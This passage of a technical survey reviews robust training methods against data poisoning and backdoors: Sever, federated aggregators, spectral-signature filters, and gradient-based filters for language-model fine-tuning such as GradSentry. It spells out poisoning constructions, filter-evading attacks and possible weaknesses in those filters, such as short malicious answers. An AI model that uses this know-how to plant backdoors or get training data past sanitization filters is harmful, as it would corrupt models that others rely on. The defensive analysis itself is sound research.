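The grid also makes Sever's limits on individual clean gradients, L and β, unnecessary. Besides bounded covariance, the algorithm needs only a smooth average objective. For example, suppose half the losses are h + g and half are h − g, where h is smooth but g has kinks. The kinks cancel in the clean average, but they may not cancel in the training data once an adversary has replaced some examples. Gao and colleagues point out that known efficient methods for finding approximate stationary points need a smooth objective, so Sever might have no suitable base learner here.

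Gao and colleagues also analyse plain per-step filtering, which estimates the gradient at wₜ itself. It achieves the same rate with about d/ε examples, but the proof again assumes a finite L. Since rounding w changes the true gradient by at most σ√ε, the grid probably matters more for the proof than for the quality of the model.

The grid algorithm uses σ to set the spacing. If the user doesn't know σ, a lower bound is enough, and an initial run of the filter can supply one, because too fine a grid affects the error only logarithmically. If even the average objective has kinks, the algorithm can smooth it by evaluating each loss at w plus a separate small random shift. This replaces σ in the error bound with σ + K, where K is the maximum slope of the average objective.

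### Escaping saddle points

An algorithm needs the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives, to detect a saddle point. If the function curves downward in some direction at a saddle point, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points along that direction. At a second-order stationary point, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues.

*Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) filters the Hessians as well as the gradients. It treats each example's Hessian as a vector with d² entries and estimates the average Hessian with the same kind of filter. If the gradient is too small to be useful but the estimated Hessian has a clearly negative eigenvalue, the algorithm can move along the corresponding eigenvector.

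This works for the two-parameter model. At the origin, each example's Hessian is

[0, −y; −y, 0].

The off-diagonal entries are −1 for clean examples and 99 for outliers, so with 1% outliers the average Hessian is exactly zero and the saddle point can't be detected from it. But the outliers raise the variance of the Hessians to 198 in one direction. A filter with a limit of 12 removes them, and the remaining Hessian has an eigenvalue of −1 in the direction (1, 1). Following that direction leads away from the origin towards a solution with ab = 1.

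In general, the algorithm finds a point where the gradient has length at most order σ_g√ε and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below about −σ_H√ε. Here σ_g² and σ_H² bound the variance of the clean gradients and Hessians in any direction. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm never leaves a bounded region, which has to be checked for each problem. Li and colleagues compare this with an earlier method by Yin and co-authors, which robustly estimates only gradients and adds random perturbations. The earlier method's curvature error is of order (εd)^(1/5), so it grows with the number of parameters, d.

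The price is a sample of about d²/ε examples, because a Hessian has d² entries:

| Method | Guarantee | Order of n, without logarithms | For d = 100, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sever | stationary to within σ√ε | dL²/(εσ²) | 4 million if L = 20σ |
| Per-step filtering, with or without a grid | excess loss Dσ√ε if convex | d/ε | 10,000 |
| Per-step filtering of gradients and Hessians | second-order stationary to within σ_g√ε and σ_H√ε | d²/ε | 1 million |

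Li and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms need a number of examples that grows with the square of the dimension. They study matrix sensing, the task of recovering an unknown d × d matrix of low rank from weighted sums of its entries. Their lower bound covers statistical query algorithms, which request approximate averages over the data distribution instead of looking at individual examples. Many common methods, including spectral ones, are of this kind. Even when the unknown matrix has rank one, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or answers more precise than, for example, d^1.99 examples could provide. With unlimited computing time, a sample proportional to d would be enough. The result applies only to matrix sensing and leaves open whether an efficient algorithm outside this class could do better.

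Matrix sensing also shows an advantage of estimating gradients repeatedly. If the measurements contain no noise, the clean gradients shrink to zero as the algorithm approaches the solution. Their variance shrinks too, so each estimate is more accurate than the last, and the algorithm can recover the matrix to any precision despite the outliers. The loss-based filter of Haddock and co-authors succeeds for the same reason. However, the matrix sensing theorem allows a contamination fraction of only order 1/(κ³r³), where r is the rank and κ is at least 36. Ignoring the unspecified constant, that is at most about 0.002%.

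Storing the Hessians would be impractical for most neural networks, because a single example's Hessian is as large as the full covariance matrix of the gradients.

### When every step brings new gradients

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error and collects new data as it improves. Sever removes examples from a fixed dataset, so it doesn't apply directly. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun (2021) instead filter the data used for each update of the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Their adversary can change the rewards and the environment's responses in up to a fraction ε of the episodes (complete attempts at the task). Their method, filtered policy gradient, finds a policy within order ε^(1/4) of the best one, even if the false rewards are arbitrarily large. They also prove that no algorithm can do better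 than order ε. At 1% contamination, these rates are 0.32 and 0.01, ignoring constants, so there may be considerable room for improvement.

Per-step filtering also suits federated learning, a form of distributed training in which clients such as phones or hospitals keep their data and send only gradients or model updates to a server that averages them. A malicious client can send any vector. The server has only one vector per client to filter, often 100 or fewer in total, but each may have millions of entries.

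One filter for this setting is RandEigen, from *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. It first multiplies the n × d matrix of client vectors by a random matrix, which shortens each vector from d entries to about 100 ln d, or about 1,250 for a model with 262,144 parameters. This approximately preserves the distances between vectors. RandEigen then uses power iteration to find the direction in which the shortened vectors vary most. It removes each client with probability proportional to its distance from the average in that direction, and repeats.

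RandEigen stops when the largest variance changes by less than one part in 100,000 between rounds, when less than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the clients remains, or after 2εn rounds. The server then averages the original vectors of the remaining clients. The total work is proportional to nd, up to logarithmic factors.

The paper reports that RandEigen was about 15 times faster than an earlier filter at d = 1,000 and more than 300 times faster at about d = 9,000. The earlier filter built a full covariance matrix, which is very slow for large d, so these figures don't compare RandEigen with the fastest alternatives. The paper calls RandEigen the first method with near-linear running time and an error bound independent of d, but Li and colleagues had already cited several such methods, published from 2019 onwards. With only 100 clients, the server can also compute the projections onto the top singular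 direction exactly, with little computation. It takes the inner product of every pair of centred vectors and finds the top eigenvector of the resulting 100 × 100 matrix, which gives the clients' projections. This takes about 10,000d multiplications, compared with about 125,000d for the random projection at 262,144 parameters. The random projection saves work only when there are many more clients.

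In the tests, 20% of the clients were malicious. RandEigen and two earlier filters gave similar accuracy against most attacks, but not against one designed to get past the earlier filters. Under that attack, accuracy on handwritten digits was 93.4% with RandEigen and about 10%, no better than guessing, with either earlier filter. When the language model BERT was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, accuracy was 92.7% with RandEigen and 44% and 47% with the others. Without an attack, accuracy with RandEigen was at most 2 percentage points lower than with a plain average.

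To save memory in these tests, the earlier filters divided each vector into chunks of 1,000 entries and filtered each chunk separately, which weakened them. Each chunk can have an error of order σ√ε, and over the image model's 262 chunks these errors can combine to about 16 times that. The attack also exploited the filters' fixed variance limits, which RandEigen doesn't have, so the results don't show how well RandEigen would resist an attack designed for its stopping rule.

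RandEigen's proof offers little reassurance on this point. It bounds the expected error by

√20 × (2/ε + 2) × σ,

where σ² is the largest variance of the clean vectors in any direction. This bound doesn't depend on d, but it grows as contamination falls. It is about 188σ at 5% contamination and 903σ at 1%. The covariance-agnostic filter described earlier has a bound of 0.25σ at 1%. Even deleting unusually long gradients, which allows an error of about εσ√d, has a smaller worst-case error than 903σ unless the model has more than about 8 billion parameters. The case for RandEigen therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

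Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that SpectralKrum, a different spectral filter, gave no consistent advantage when malicious updates resembled honest ones. SpectralKrum keeps the server's last 50 averaged updates and finds the subspace in which they mostly lie. It projects the new client updates into this subspace and selects those closest to their neighbours. It then discards any with an unusually large component outside the subspace and averages the rest.

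Tripathi and colleagues tested SpectralKrum on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, using a small network and data split very unevenly across clients. Two of the ten clients in each round were malicious. When these clients trained on false labels, SpectralKrum's accuracy averaged 39.0% over the training rounds, compared with 57.1% for the geometric median. They explain that false labels produce updates that stay largely within the subspace of honest updates, so the test for components outside that subspace misses them.

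That explanation accounts for only part of the gap. With no malicious clients, SpectralKrum averaged 44.5% and the geometric median 57.8%, so most of the difference existed before any attack. DnC-PMF, another spectral method in the comparison, filters the current updates by the size of their projections, which is closer to what Sever does. Its accuracy was 51.6% without an attack and 50.5% with false labels.

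A filter like Sever's can also detect malicious updates that lie inside the honest subspace, because clients that push far in one direction raise the variance there too. Variation among honest updates limits such a filter, and this variation is large when clients have very different data.

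## Tests on regression and spam classification

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on ridge regression and support vector machines, using one synthetic and one real dataset for each. The real datasets were for predicting the activity of drug molecules and detecting spam in emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers added outliers equal to between 0.5% and 10% of the clean data, then measured the resulting model's error on separate test examples.

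Diakonikolas and colleagues compared Sever with six baselines. One removes no data. Four run the same loop as Sever but score each example differently: by how far its features are from their mean, its loss, the length of its gradient, or how far its gradient is from the average gradient. These four removed the same share of the data as Sever over the same number of rounds, so any difference in the results comes from the score. The sixth, RANSAC, fits models to many random subsets of the data and keeps the best one. They picked the best by its test error, which a real user couldn't do, but RANSAC still performed poorly.

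### An attack on ridge regression

The synthetic regression data had 5,000 training examples with 500 independent Gaussian features. Each response was w*·x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The drug data came from ChEMBL, a public database of bioactive molecules, and had 410 features, 3,084 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

The attack tries to make the base learner return w = 0, so that the model predicts zero for every example. Let m be the number of outliers, and α and β two positive numbers that the attacker chooses. Every outlier has the response −β and the features

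x_b = (1/(αm)) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the clean examples. At w = 0, the gradient of a clean example is −yᵢxᵢ and that of an outlier is βx_b. The outliers' gradients add up to (β/α) Σ yᵢxᵢ, which exactly cancels the clean gradients if α = β. The ridge penalty also has a zero gradient at w = 0, so the fit stays there. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned α and β separately to get past particular defences, and added a little Gaussian noise to each outlier's features because this increased the error.

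The synthetic data show why the outliers are hard to find. Take 500 of them, equal to 10% of the clean data, with α = β = 1, and suppose that w* has length 1. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ is then about 5,000w*, so the outliers lie 10 units from the origin in the direction of w*. After the first fit, the scores are roughly:

| Score at w = 0 | Clean examples, average | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the features | 22 | 10 |
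| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length of the gradient | 18 | 10 |
| Sever's outlier score | 3 | 100 |

The outliers look ordinary by every measure except the last. Only about eight of the 5,000 clean examples would have a higher outlier score.

With fewer outliers, each needs a larger gradient to have the same total effect. If there were 100 outliers (2%), each would need a gradient of length 50, longer than about 97% of the clean gradients. With 50 outliers (1%), each would need a length of 100, which almost no clean gradient reaches. This fits the results of Diakonikolas and colleagues, whose attack needed at least about 2% outliers to succeed on the synthetic data and about 5% on the drug data.

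### Results for regression

The researchers ran every defence on three fresh sets of outliers at each contamination level and reported the median error. When they tuned the attack to defeat the baselines, Sever did substantially better than all the baselines once contamination exceeded about 1.5% on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data.

At 10% contamination on the drug data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines. The error without added outliers was 1.23, so the outliers raised it by 0.19 with Sever and 0.28 with the best baseline, a modest advantage over that baseline. Diakonikolas and colleagues also tuned the attack to do as much damage to Sever as possible on this data, and report that Sever's error remained relatively small.

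At low contamination, every method had a lower error than the 1.23 from ordinary training on the original drug dataset. Diakonikolas and colleagues think the original data already contained a few natural outliers, which all the filters removed. Centring the features before training, using their 2017 filter to estimate the mean, also noticeably reduced the error on this dataset.

### Why filtering can be worse than doing nothing

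Most of the baselines did worse than no defence in the regression tests. Histograms of the scores at 10% contamination show why. For the feature-length and loss filters, the outliers' scores were well inside the range of the clean scores, so these filters mostly deleted clean examples. With Sever's score, the outliers were clearly in the tail.

Deleting clean examples gives the outliers a larger share of the remaining data, and the effect also depends on which clean examples are deleted. In the synthetic example above, the clean data pull the model towards w* with a total force of Σ yᵢxᵢ. The examples with the highest loss at w = 0 have the largest responses and pull hardest. Deleting the 20% of clean examples with the highest loss would remove about 65% of this force. The outliers would then move the fit past zero, to about −0.06w*, and the mean squared error would rise from 1.01 to 1.14.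 The outliers' own loss would fall below 0.1, making them even harder to find in the next round.

The loss filter fails here because the outliers are coordinated. Loss identifies outliers much better when their errors are independent. Haddock and colleagues added large random errors to 5% or 10% of the responses in an otherwise noiseless polynomial regression problem. They gave their loss-based method the true share of clean data, and it reached a lower error than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with a fitted curve close to the true one. Random errors of that size partly cancel, and a model that fits the clean data still has a large loss on each corrupted response.

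### Attacks on support vector machines

The attacks on classifiers came from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and chooses poisoned examples to maximize test error while still passing the defender's filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a support vector machine's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews.

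One attack starts by choosing decoy parameters with high error on the test data but low loss on the training data. It then searches for poisoned examples that make the base learner return these parameters. The attacker can require the poisoned examples to have low loss under the decoy parameters, so a filter that removes examples with high loss will keep them.

Koh and colleagues designed the attacks to evade five filters, which did not include Sever. The most similar of the five uses the top singular vectors of the features instead of the gradients. It assumes that clean data lie near the subspace these vectors span and removes examples far from it, whereas Sever removes examples whose gradients extend far along the top singular direction. An attacker can evade the feature-based filter by placing many poisoned examples close together, which tilts the subspace to include them. Koh and colleagues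 proved that, for a two-class support vector machine and filters with fixed, convex limits, two distinct poisoned points can achieve anything a more varied set could. But concentrating the outliers also aligns their gradients, which is the pattern Sever detects. The attacks were therefore strong against the baselines but probably not the hardest possible test for Sever.

### Results for classification

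The synthetic classification data again had 500 Gaussian features, and the label was the sign of w*·x plus a little noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated 56 sets of outliers at each contamination level, from 0.5% to 3%, by varying the settings of the attack. Without outliers, the test error was 5.8%. The attack that most damaged the loss filter raised that filter's error above 30% at 1.5% contamination, while Sever's error stayed close to 5.8%. The attack that most damaged Sever raised its error to at most 9.05%, which was still lower than the loss filter's.

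The Enron dataset had 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails, with 5,116 features each. A model trained on the clean data misclassified about 3% of the test emails. At 1% contamination, which is about 41 added emails, Sever's worst error across all the attacks was 7.34%, or 76 test emails. The baselines' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%, or 139 to 212 emails. A gap of at least 63 emails is far too large to be due to the choice of test set. No single attack defeated all the baselines, so each did well against some attacks, but only Sever avoided very large errors against every attack at this contamination level.

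At 3% contamination, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. Its error was at most 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues examined (they mention 96 settings elsewhere). In the other six, some outliers had zero gradient until Sever removed the first group and refitted the model, so two rounds of filtering were not enough. With three rounds that each removed a smaller share of the data, the error on all six fell to at most 7.4%.

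| Test | Outliers added | Error on clean data | Sever | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Synthetic classification, worst attack on Sever | up to 3% | 5.8% | at most 9.05% | higher than Sever |
| Enron spam, worst attack on each method | 1% | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43% to 20.48% |
| Enron spam, worst attack on Sever, two rounds | 3% | 3% | 13.53% | higher than Sever |
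| Enron spam, the six difficult attacks, three rounds | 3% | 3% | at most 7.4% | not reported |

The third round is a reasonable correction, but the researchers chose it after seeing the test errors. They tested it on the same six attacks and did not search for new attacks against the longer procedure. An attacker who knew that the filter would run three times could try to hide a fourth group of outliers behind the first three. The search that produced the six difficult attacks was not designed to create hidden groups, so a deliberate attempt might well succeed. A filter that runs until the variance is low would be harder to defeat this way.

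### What the researchers knew and a user would not

Every filter removed a share of the data calculated from the true contamination fraction. This gave Sever no unfair advantage over the other filters, but a user who has to guess the fraction should expect larger errors.

Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the strength of regularisation, the penalty on large parameters, using the uncorrupted data, but a user would have to choose it using the poisoned data. The choice matters because stronger regularisation can make a classifier more vulnerable to poisoning, as Koh and colleagues found. A strongly regularised model is less able to fit the few poisoned examples, so their losses and gradients stay large and they keep influencing its parameters.

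Some of the attacks were tuned against Sever, which makes the results more convincing than tests on attacks that ignore the defence. But the tuning only searched over the settings of existing attack procedures. Koh and colleagues wrote the limits of two of their five filters into the attacker's optimisation problem. Those two filters remove examples too far from the average of their class. Diakonikolas and colleagues did not report a comparable attack built around Sever's own rule. None of the attacks in the Sever tests deleted clean examples.

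The datasets were small, which may have made the attacks look stronger than they would be in larger applications. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that two older attacks on images of handwritten ones and sevens became less effective as the training set grew, even with poisoned examples held at 3% of the set. Because the attacks and data were different, this is only weak evidence of what would happen with a larger collection of emails.

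### The gap between the theorem and the tests

Sever's theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because they used the fixed-share rule instead of the random threshold and the variance test. Even with the proven filter, the datasets would have been too small for the known bounds. At 1% contamination, the bound of order d/ε for the hinge loss is about 120 times the number of emails in the Enron task. Only the synthetic regression data reach d/ε, with exactly 500/0.1 = 5,000 examples at 10% contamination, but the theorem for squared loss requires d⁵/ε², or about 3 × 10¹⁵ examples. The drug data, with 3,084 examples, fall short of both d/ε (4,100) and d⁵/ε² (about 10¹⁵). In their conference talk, Diakonikolas and colleagues described the required sample sizes as polynomial but "not super tight".

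The clean gradients in the experiments may have satisfied the theorem's conditions, but the theorem would then guarantee little about the spam results. For the hinge loss, it allows an excess loss of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at 1% contamination before any constant factor. A model with all its parameters at zero can't tell spam from other mail and has a hinge loss of 1, so a constant factor of about three would make the guarantee useless, while the measured error was 7.34%. The experiments are evidence that searching along the top singular direction is a good way to find coordinated outliers, but they do not confirm the theorem's error rate.

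### Independent tests

Independent comparisons on similar tasks appear to be rare. Diakonikolas and colleagues published their code and attacks, so their experiments are fairly easy to repeat, although the plotting scripts use stored results unless someone reruns the experiments. Related work has mostly tested other methods under other conditions. For example, *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), by Prasad and colleagues, tests per-step filtering on synthetic regression data with 10% contamination but does not name Sever among its baselines. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) reuses the drug data but corrupts only the responses, so its errors are not comparable with Sever's. *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (2026) includes a test of its spectral method on 600 artificial gradients in 10 dimensions, with no refitting.

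Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning*, compared Sever directly with their own method. Their method gives each example a weight that falls exponentially with its loss, making it a soft version of a loss filter. The user supplies only an upper limit on the contamination fraction. They gave Sever the same limit in place of the true fraction, which tests how well Sever works with a cautious estimate.

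In linear regression, the two methods performed about equally well. The data had 40 examples with 10 features, and about 20% of the responses had heavy-tailed noise. Both methods reduced the error by almost half compared with ordinary least squares, even though the supplied limit was 40%, about twice the share of noisy responses.

Osama and colleagues tested Sever on logistic regression with two features, where it did no better than ordinary training. About 5% of the 100 examples were outliers in a tight cluster with the wrong label, and the supplied upper limit on the share of outliers was 30%. Sever and ordinary training both shifted the dividing line towards the outliers, while the new method hardly moved it. The error was measured as the angle between the fitted and the true line, which exaggerates the practical damage. The clean data lie almost on a straight line that crosses the true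 boundary at a right angle. Tilting the boundary by 60 degrees about the centre of the data would therefore fit the outliers' wrong labels but change the predictions for only about 4% of clean examples. Sever's theorem limits the gradient of the clean objective, but it still allows large errors in directions that the clean data barely determine.

Sever also did worse than the new method at finding the main direction of a two-dimensional dataset, and its estimates of a covariance matrix sometimes failed completely. Both tests used at most 50 examples, with outliers drawn from a distribution with infinite variance.

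The only real dataset in the comparison recorded nine features for each of 683 breast tumours. Osama and colleagues relabelled 40 malignant tumours, about 10% of the training data, as benign. Ordinary training and Sever both classified 245 of the 274 test cases correctly (89.42%), and the new method classified 250 correctly (91.24%). Ordinary training missed 28 malignant tumours, Sever missed 26, and the new method missed 21.

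A difference of five cases on a single split is weak evidence that the new method is better. The comparison does show that Sever can fail to improve on ordinary training when the dimension is low and the corruption consists of wrong labels. With nine features, √d is only 3, so measuring variance in one direction has little advantage over measuring length. Osama and colleagues did not test the high-dimensional, coordinated attacks that Sever was designed to resist. Their loss-based weights might do badly against outliers with low loss, which Koh and colleagues' methods can produce.

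## Spectral filters on neural networks

The attacks in Sever's experiments made a model worse on ordinary test data. Most spectral filters for neural networks defend against backdoors instead. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a mark in the corner of an image, in which case it produces an output the attacker chose. The attacker installs the backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with that output.

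Like Sever, these filters use singular value decomposition, but they apply it to different matrices. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) decomposes a matrix of the activations that training examples produce in a late layer of the network. *Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) uses gradients with respect to the input, which measure how the loss changes when a pixel changes. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a separate matrix for each example.

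| Method | Matrix | Sign of a poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| Sever | one row per example, its gradient with respect to the parameters | large projection onto the top singular direction |
| Spectral signatures | one row per example in a class, its internal representation | large projection onto the top singular direction |
| Poison as a Cure | one row per image in a class, its gradient with respect to the pixels | projection in a cluster away from zero |
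| GradSentry | one matrix per example, its gradient with respect to the output layer | singular values of similar size |

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues first train a network on all the data, including the poisoned examples. For each class, they compute Sever's outlier score for every example with that label, using the network's representations instead of gradients. They remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the maximum number of poisoned examples they expect. After this single round of removal, they train a new network from scratch.

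A poisoned image of a plane with the label "bird" still looks like a plane, so the network has to rely on the trigger to fit the label. Its later layers therefore amplify the trigger. The filter failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels, where the trigger is too faint for it to detect.

Their condition for success is spectral separability. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W that of the poisoned ones, which make up a share ε of the class. Let μ be the mean of the mixture and v the top eigenvector of its covariance. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if there is some t > 0 for which

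Pr_D[|(X − μ)·v| > t] < ε and Pr_W[|(X − μ)·v| < t] < ε.

A cut-off at t then misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group. Tran and colleagues prove that D and W are separable if both have variance at most σ² in every direction and their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, which is about 11σ at ε = 5%. At this distance, the gap between the means adds nearly 6σ² to the variance along the line joining them, so the top eigenvector must point mostly along that line.

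"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" reports tests of the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The attack added 250 or 500 images from another class, each with a small coloured mark, to a target class. In the 16 highlighted settings, the poisoned networks assigned between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images to the target class. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of these settings. In the worst case it left 57 out of 250, too few to install the backdoor again. After retraining, the attack's success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

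The separability condition is stricter than necessary. Judging by the singular values that Tran and colleagues report for two attacks, and assuming 500 poisoned images in each, the clean and poisoned means were only about 4 clean standard deviations apart in one attack and 5.6 in the other, while the theory would require about 8. The filter also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class of pets, leaving at most six poisoned images in any of 16 tests.

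The user must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. If the target class is unknown, the algorithm filters every class. With 500 poisoned images, it would delete 750 images from each of the ten classes, or about 15% of the dataset, to remove the 1% that is poisoned.

Tran and colleagues also tried robust optimization methods, citing Sever among them, and report that these did not reliably detect the poisoned images. They give no figures. A likely reason is that a network with a working backdoor predicts the poisoned labels correctly. For a standard classifier, an example's gradient with respect to the last layer is

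(p − e)hᵀ,

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, e has a 1 at the given label and zeros elsewhere, and h is the representation. As p approaches e, this gradient shrinks to zero, but h can remain as unusual as before.

### Ten directions for source code

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) adapted spectral signatures to models that predict a function's name from its code. The triggers were pieces of dead code, such as an if statement whose condition is never true. Some attacks inserted the same code every time, while others generated it at random from a small grammar.

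Scoring examples along the top singular vector alone often missed these triggers, so the researchers used the top ten. They suggest that a change in code structure affects many dimensions of the representation, unlike a single coloured pixel. Adding more vectors didn't always improve detection, and they chose ten as a compromise between accuracy and computation.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of representation. The code2seq model reads a function as a set of paths through its syntax tree. With 5% poisoning, a fixed trigger and a fixed target name, the filter caught 17.6% of the poisoned examples when it used the average of the path encodings, and 96.9% when it used the weighted averages from which the model predicts each word of the function's name. With the weighted averages, the backdoor's success rate fell from 97.4% to 2.2%.

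Even a high detection rate may not be enough to stop a backdoor when the dataset is large. When the triggers varied, the better filter removed 96.0% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor still worked 31.6% of the time. The training set had about 490,000 clean functions and, at 5% poisoning, about 26,000 poisoned ones, of which about 1,000 remained after filtering.

### Gradients with respect to the input

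In CIFAR-10, an image's gradient with respect to the input has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value of each pixel. Chan and Ong expected this gradient to be large where the trigger is, because a network with a backdoor depends heavily on those pixels. Individual gradients are too noisy to show the pattern, so they combine many:

1. Train a network on the poisoned data and compute the input gradient of every image in a class.
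2. Subtract the class average and find the top right singular vector, which approximates the trigger.
3. Project each gradient onto this vector and fit two clusters to the projections.
4. Take the class whose two clusters are furthest apart as the attacker's target, and its cluster away from zero as the poisoned images.
5. Give those images their original label, add the recovered trigger to images from the other classes without changing their labels, and retrain for one epoch.

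The method finds the poisoned images' original label by recomputing the gradients with each possible label in the loss and choosing the label that gives these images the largest average projection.

Chan and Ong's theory models an input gradient as θμ + g, where μ is the trigger's signal, θ is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones, and g is random noise with variance η in every direction. The second-moment matrix is then

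εμμᵀ + ηI,

and its top eigenvector points along μ however small ε is. This depends on the noise being equal in all directions. If clean gradients vary more in some other direction, by more than the ε‖μ‖² that the trigger adds, the top eigenvector will point there instead. In a finite sample, chance variation can also hide a weak trigger.

Chan and Ong ran 18 experiments on CIFAR-10, using nine pairs of classes and two kinds of trigger, either a faint image over the whole picture or a single coloured pixel. In each experiment, they poisoned 10% of the images in one class. Their method identified the target class every time, caught between 84.4% and 100% of the poisoned images, and kept at least 96.8% of the clean ones. With single-pixel triggers, the backdoor's success rate after the full procedure averaged 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for spectral signatures. The two methods were about equally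 effective, but Chan and Ong did not need to know the target class or the share of poisoned images.

### GradSentry

GradSentry screens the data for fine-tuning a language model before the fine-tuning starts. It uses each example's gradient with respect to the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for every word or word fragment (token) in its vocabulary. This gradient is a matrix,

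Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ,

where the sum runs over the tokens t in the example, and pₜ, eₜ and hₜ are as in the formula for a classifier. For Llama-2-7B, the main model in the tests, it has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Zhao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute the gradient matrix for one example and keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values and divide each by their sum, which gives shares q₁ to q₁₆.
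3. Compute the spectral entropy H = −(Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ)/ln 16.
4. After scoring every example, set the threshold at the lowest point between the two main peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.
5. Remove the examples above the threshold.

H is 0 if only one of the 16 singular values is nonzero and 1 if all 16 are equal. If one is 10 and the other fifteen are 0.1 each, H is 0.27. The score ignores the singular vectors, so it doesn't depend on whether poisoned examples pull the model in the same direction. Sever's theory therefore doesn't apply, and Zhao and colleagues don't prove any condition under which the method succeeds. They expect poisoned examples to have higher entropy because the model must learn both the trigger and the ordinary task from them, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

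The tests of GradSentry used four question-answering datasets, each with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples, of which 10% were poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and the whole prompt rewritten in biblical style. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the fine-tuned models never produced the attacker's output. Their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the accuracy without filtering.

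| Dataset | Attack success without a filter | Attack success with GradSentry | Clean share of the removed examples | Clean data kept if none are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 50% to 99% | 0% | 42% to 46% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 94% to 99.5% | 0% | under 1% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 95% to 99% | 0% | under 1% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 96% to 99% | 0% | about 5% | 99.4% |

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) describes GraCeFul, an earlier filter that prevented the attacks almost as well as GradSentry. It applies a frequency transform to each example's gradient, then clusters the examples. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples in WebQA, but the attack success rate was zero in 15 of the 16 combinations and 0.3% in the other. GradSentry's advantage is clearer when the poisoned share is unusual. It caught every poisoned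 example at shares from 1% to 90%, while clustering became unreliable once most examples were poisoned. On entirely clean data, GradSentry kept 97% of examples on average and GraCeFul kept 79%.

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion parameters. It filtered whole datasets in 99 to 209 seconds, compared with 194 to 584 seconds for GraCeFul. The choice of layer matters a great deal, because the automatic threshold flagged practically every example as poisoned when GradSentry used the gradients of some middle layers.

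Zhao and colleagues also plotted the entropy scores for six other models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral and GLM-4-9B. Poisoned examples had higher entropy in all of them, but the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80. These plots covered one dataset, and none of the models had more than about 9 billion parameters.

The tests don't rule out the simpler explanation that GradSentry detects long answers. Each token contributes one product to the gradient matrix, so r tokens produce at most r non-zero singular values, and H can't exceed ln r/ln 16. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a three-token answer can score at most 0.40 and an eight-token answer at most 0.75. The best thresholds for three of the four datasets were about 0.75. Every attack appended the same invitation to click on a link, which probably adds about a dozen tokens to a short factual answer.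 Detecting length would explain why the kind of trigger made little difference.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows the whole method, including the layer and the threshold rule. The attacker added harmless sentences to the prompt and kept the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example. However, the attacker had to keep the same malicious text, so the answers remained long. A more revealing test would use a very short malicious answer, such as "no" in place of "yes".

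They acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search directly for low-entropy poisoned examples, and they claim robustness only to the attack they tried. Such a search would be difficult because text can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixel values can, but a short malicious answer might make it unnecessary.

### Comparison with known unsafe behaviour

If the user has examples of the behaviour to avoid, a filter can compare gradients with those of the examples instead of looking for outliers. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ordinary fine-tuning data, which can weaken a language model's safety training even without an attacker.

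The method computes each example's gradient in the last four blocks of the network and compresses it to 64 numbers per layer. An example's score is the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of unsafe responses. Scoring 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, or about 31 milliseconds of GPU time per example, which is similar to GradSentry's time.

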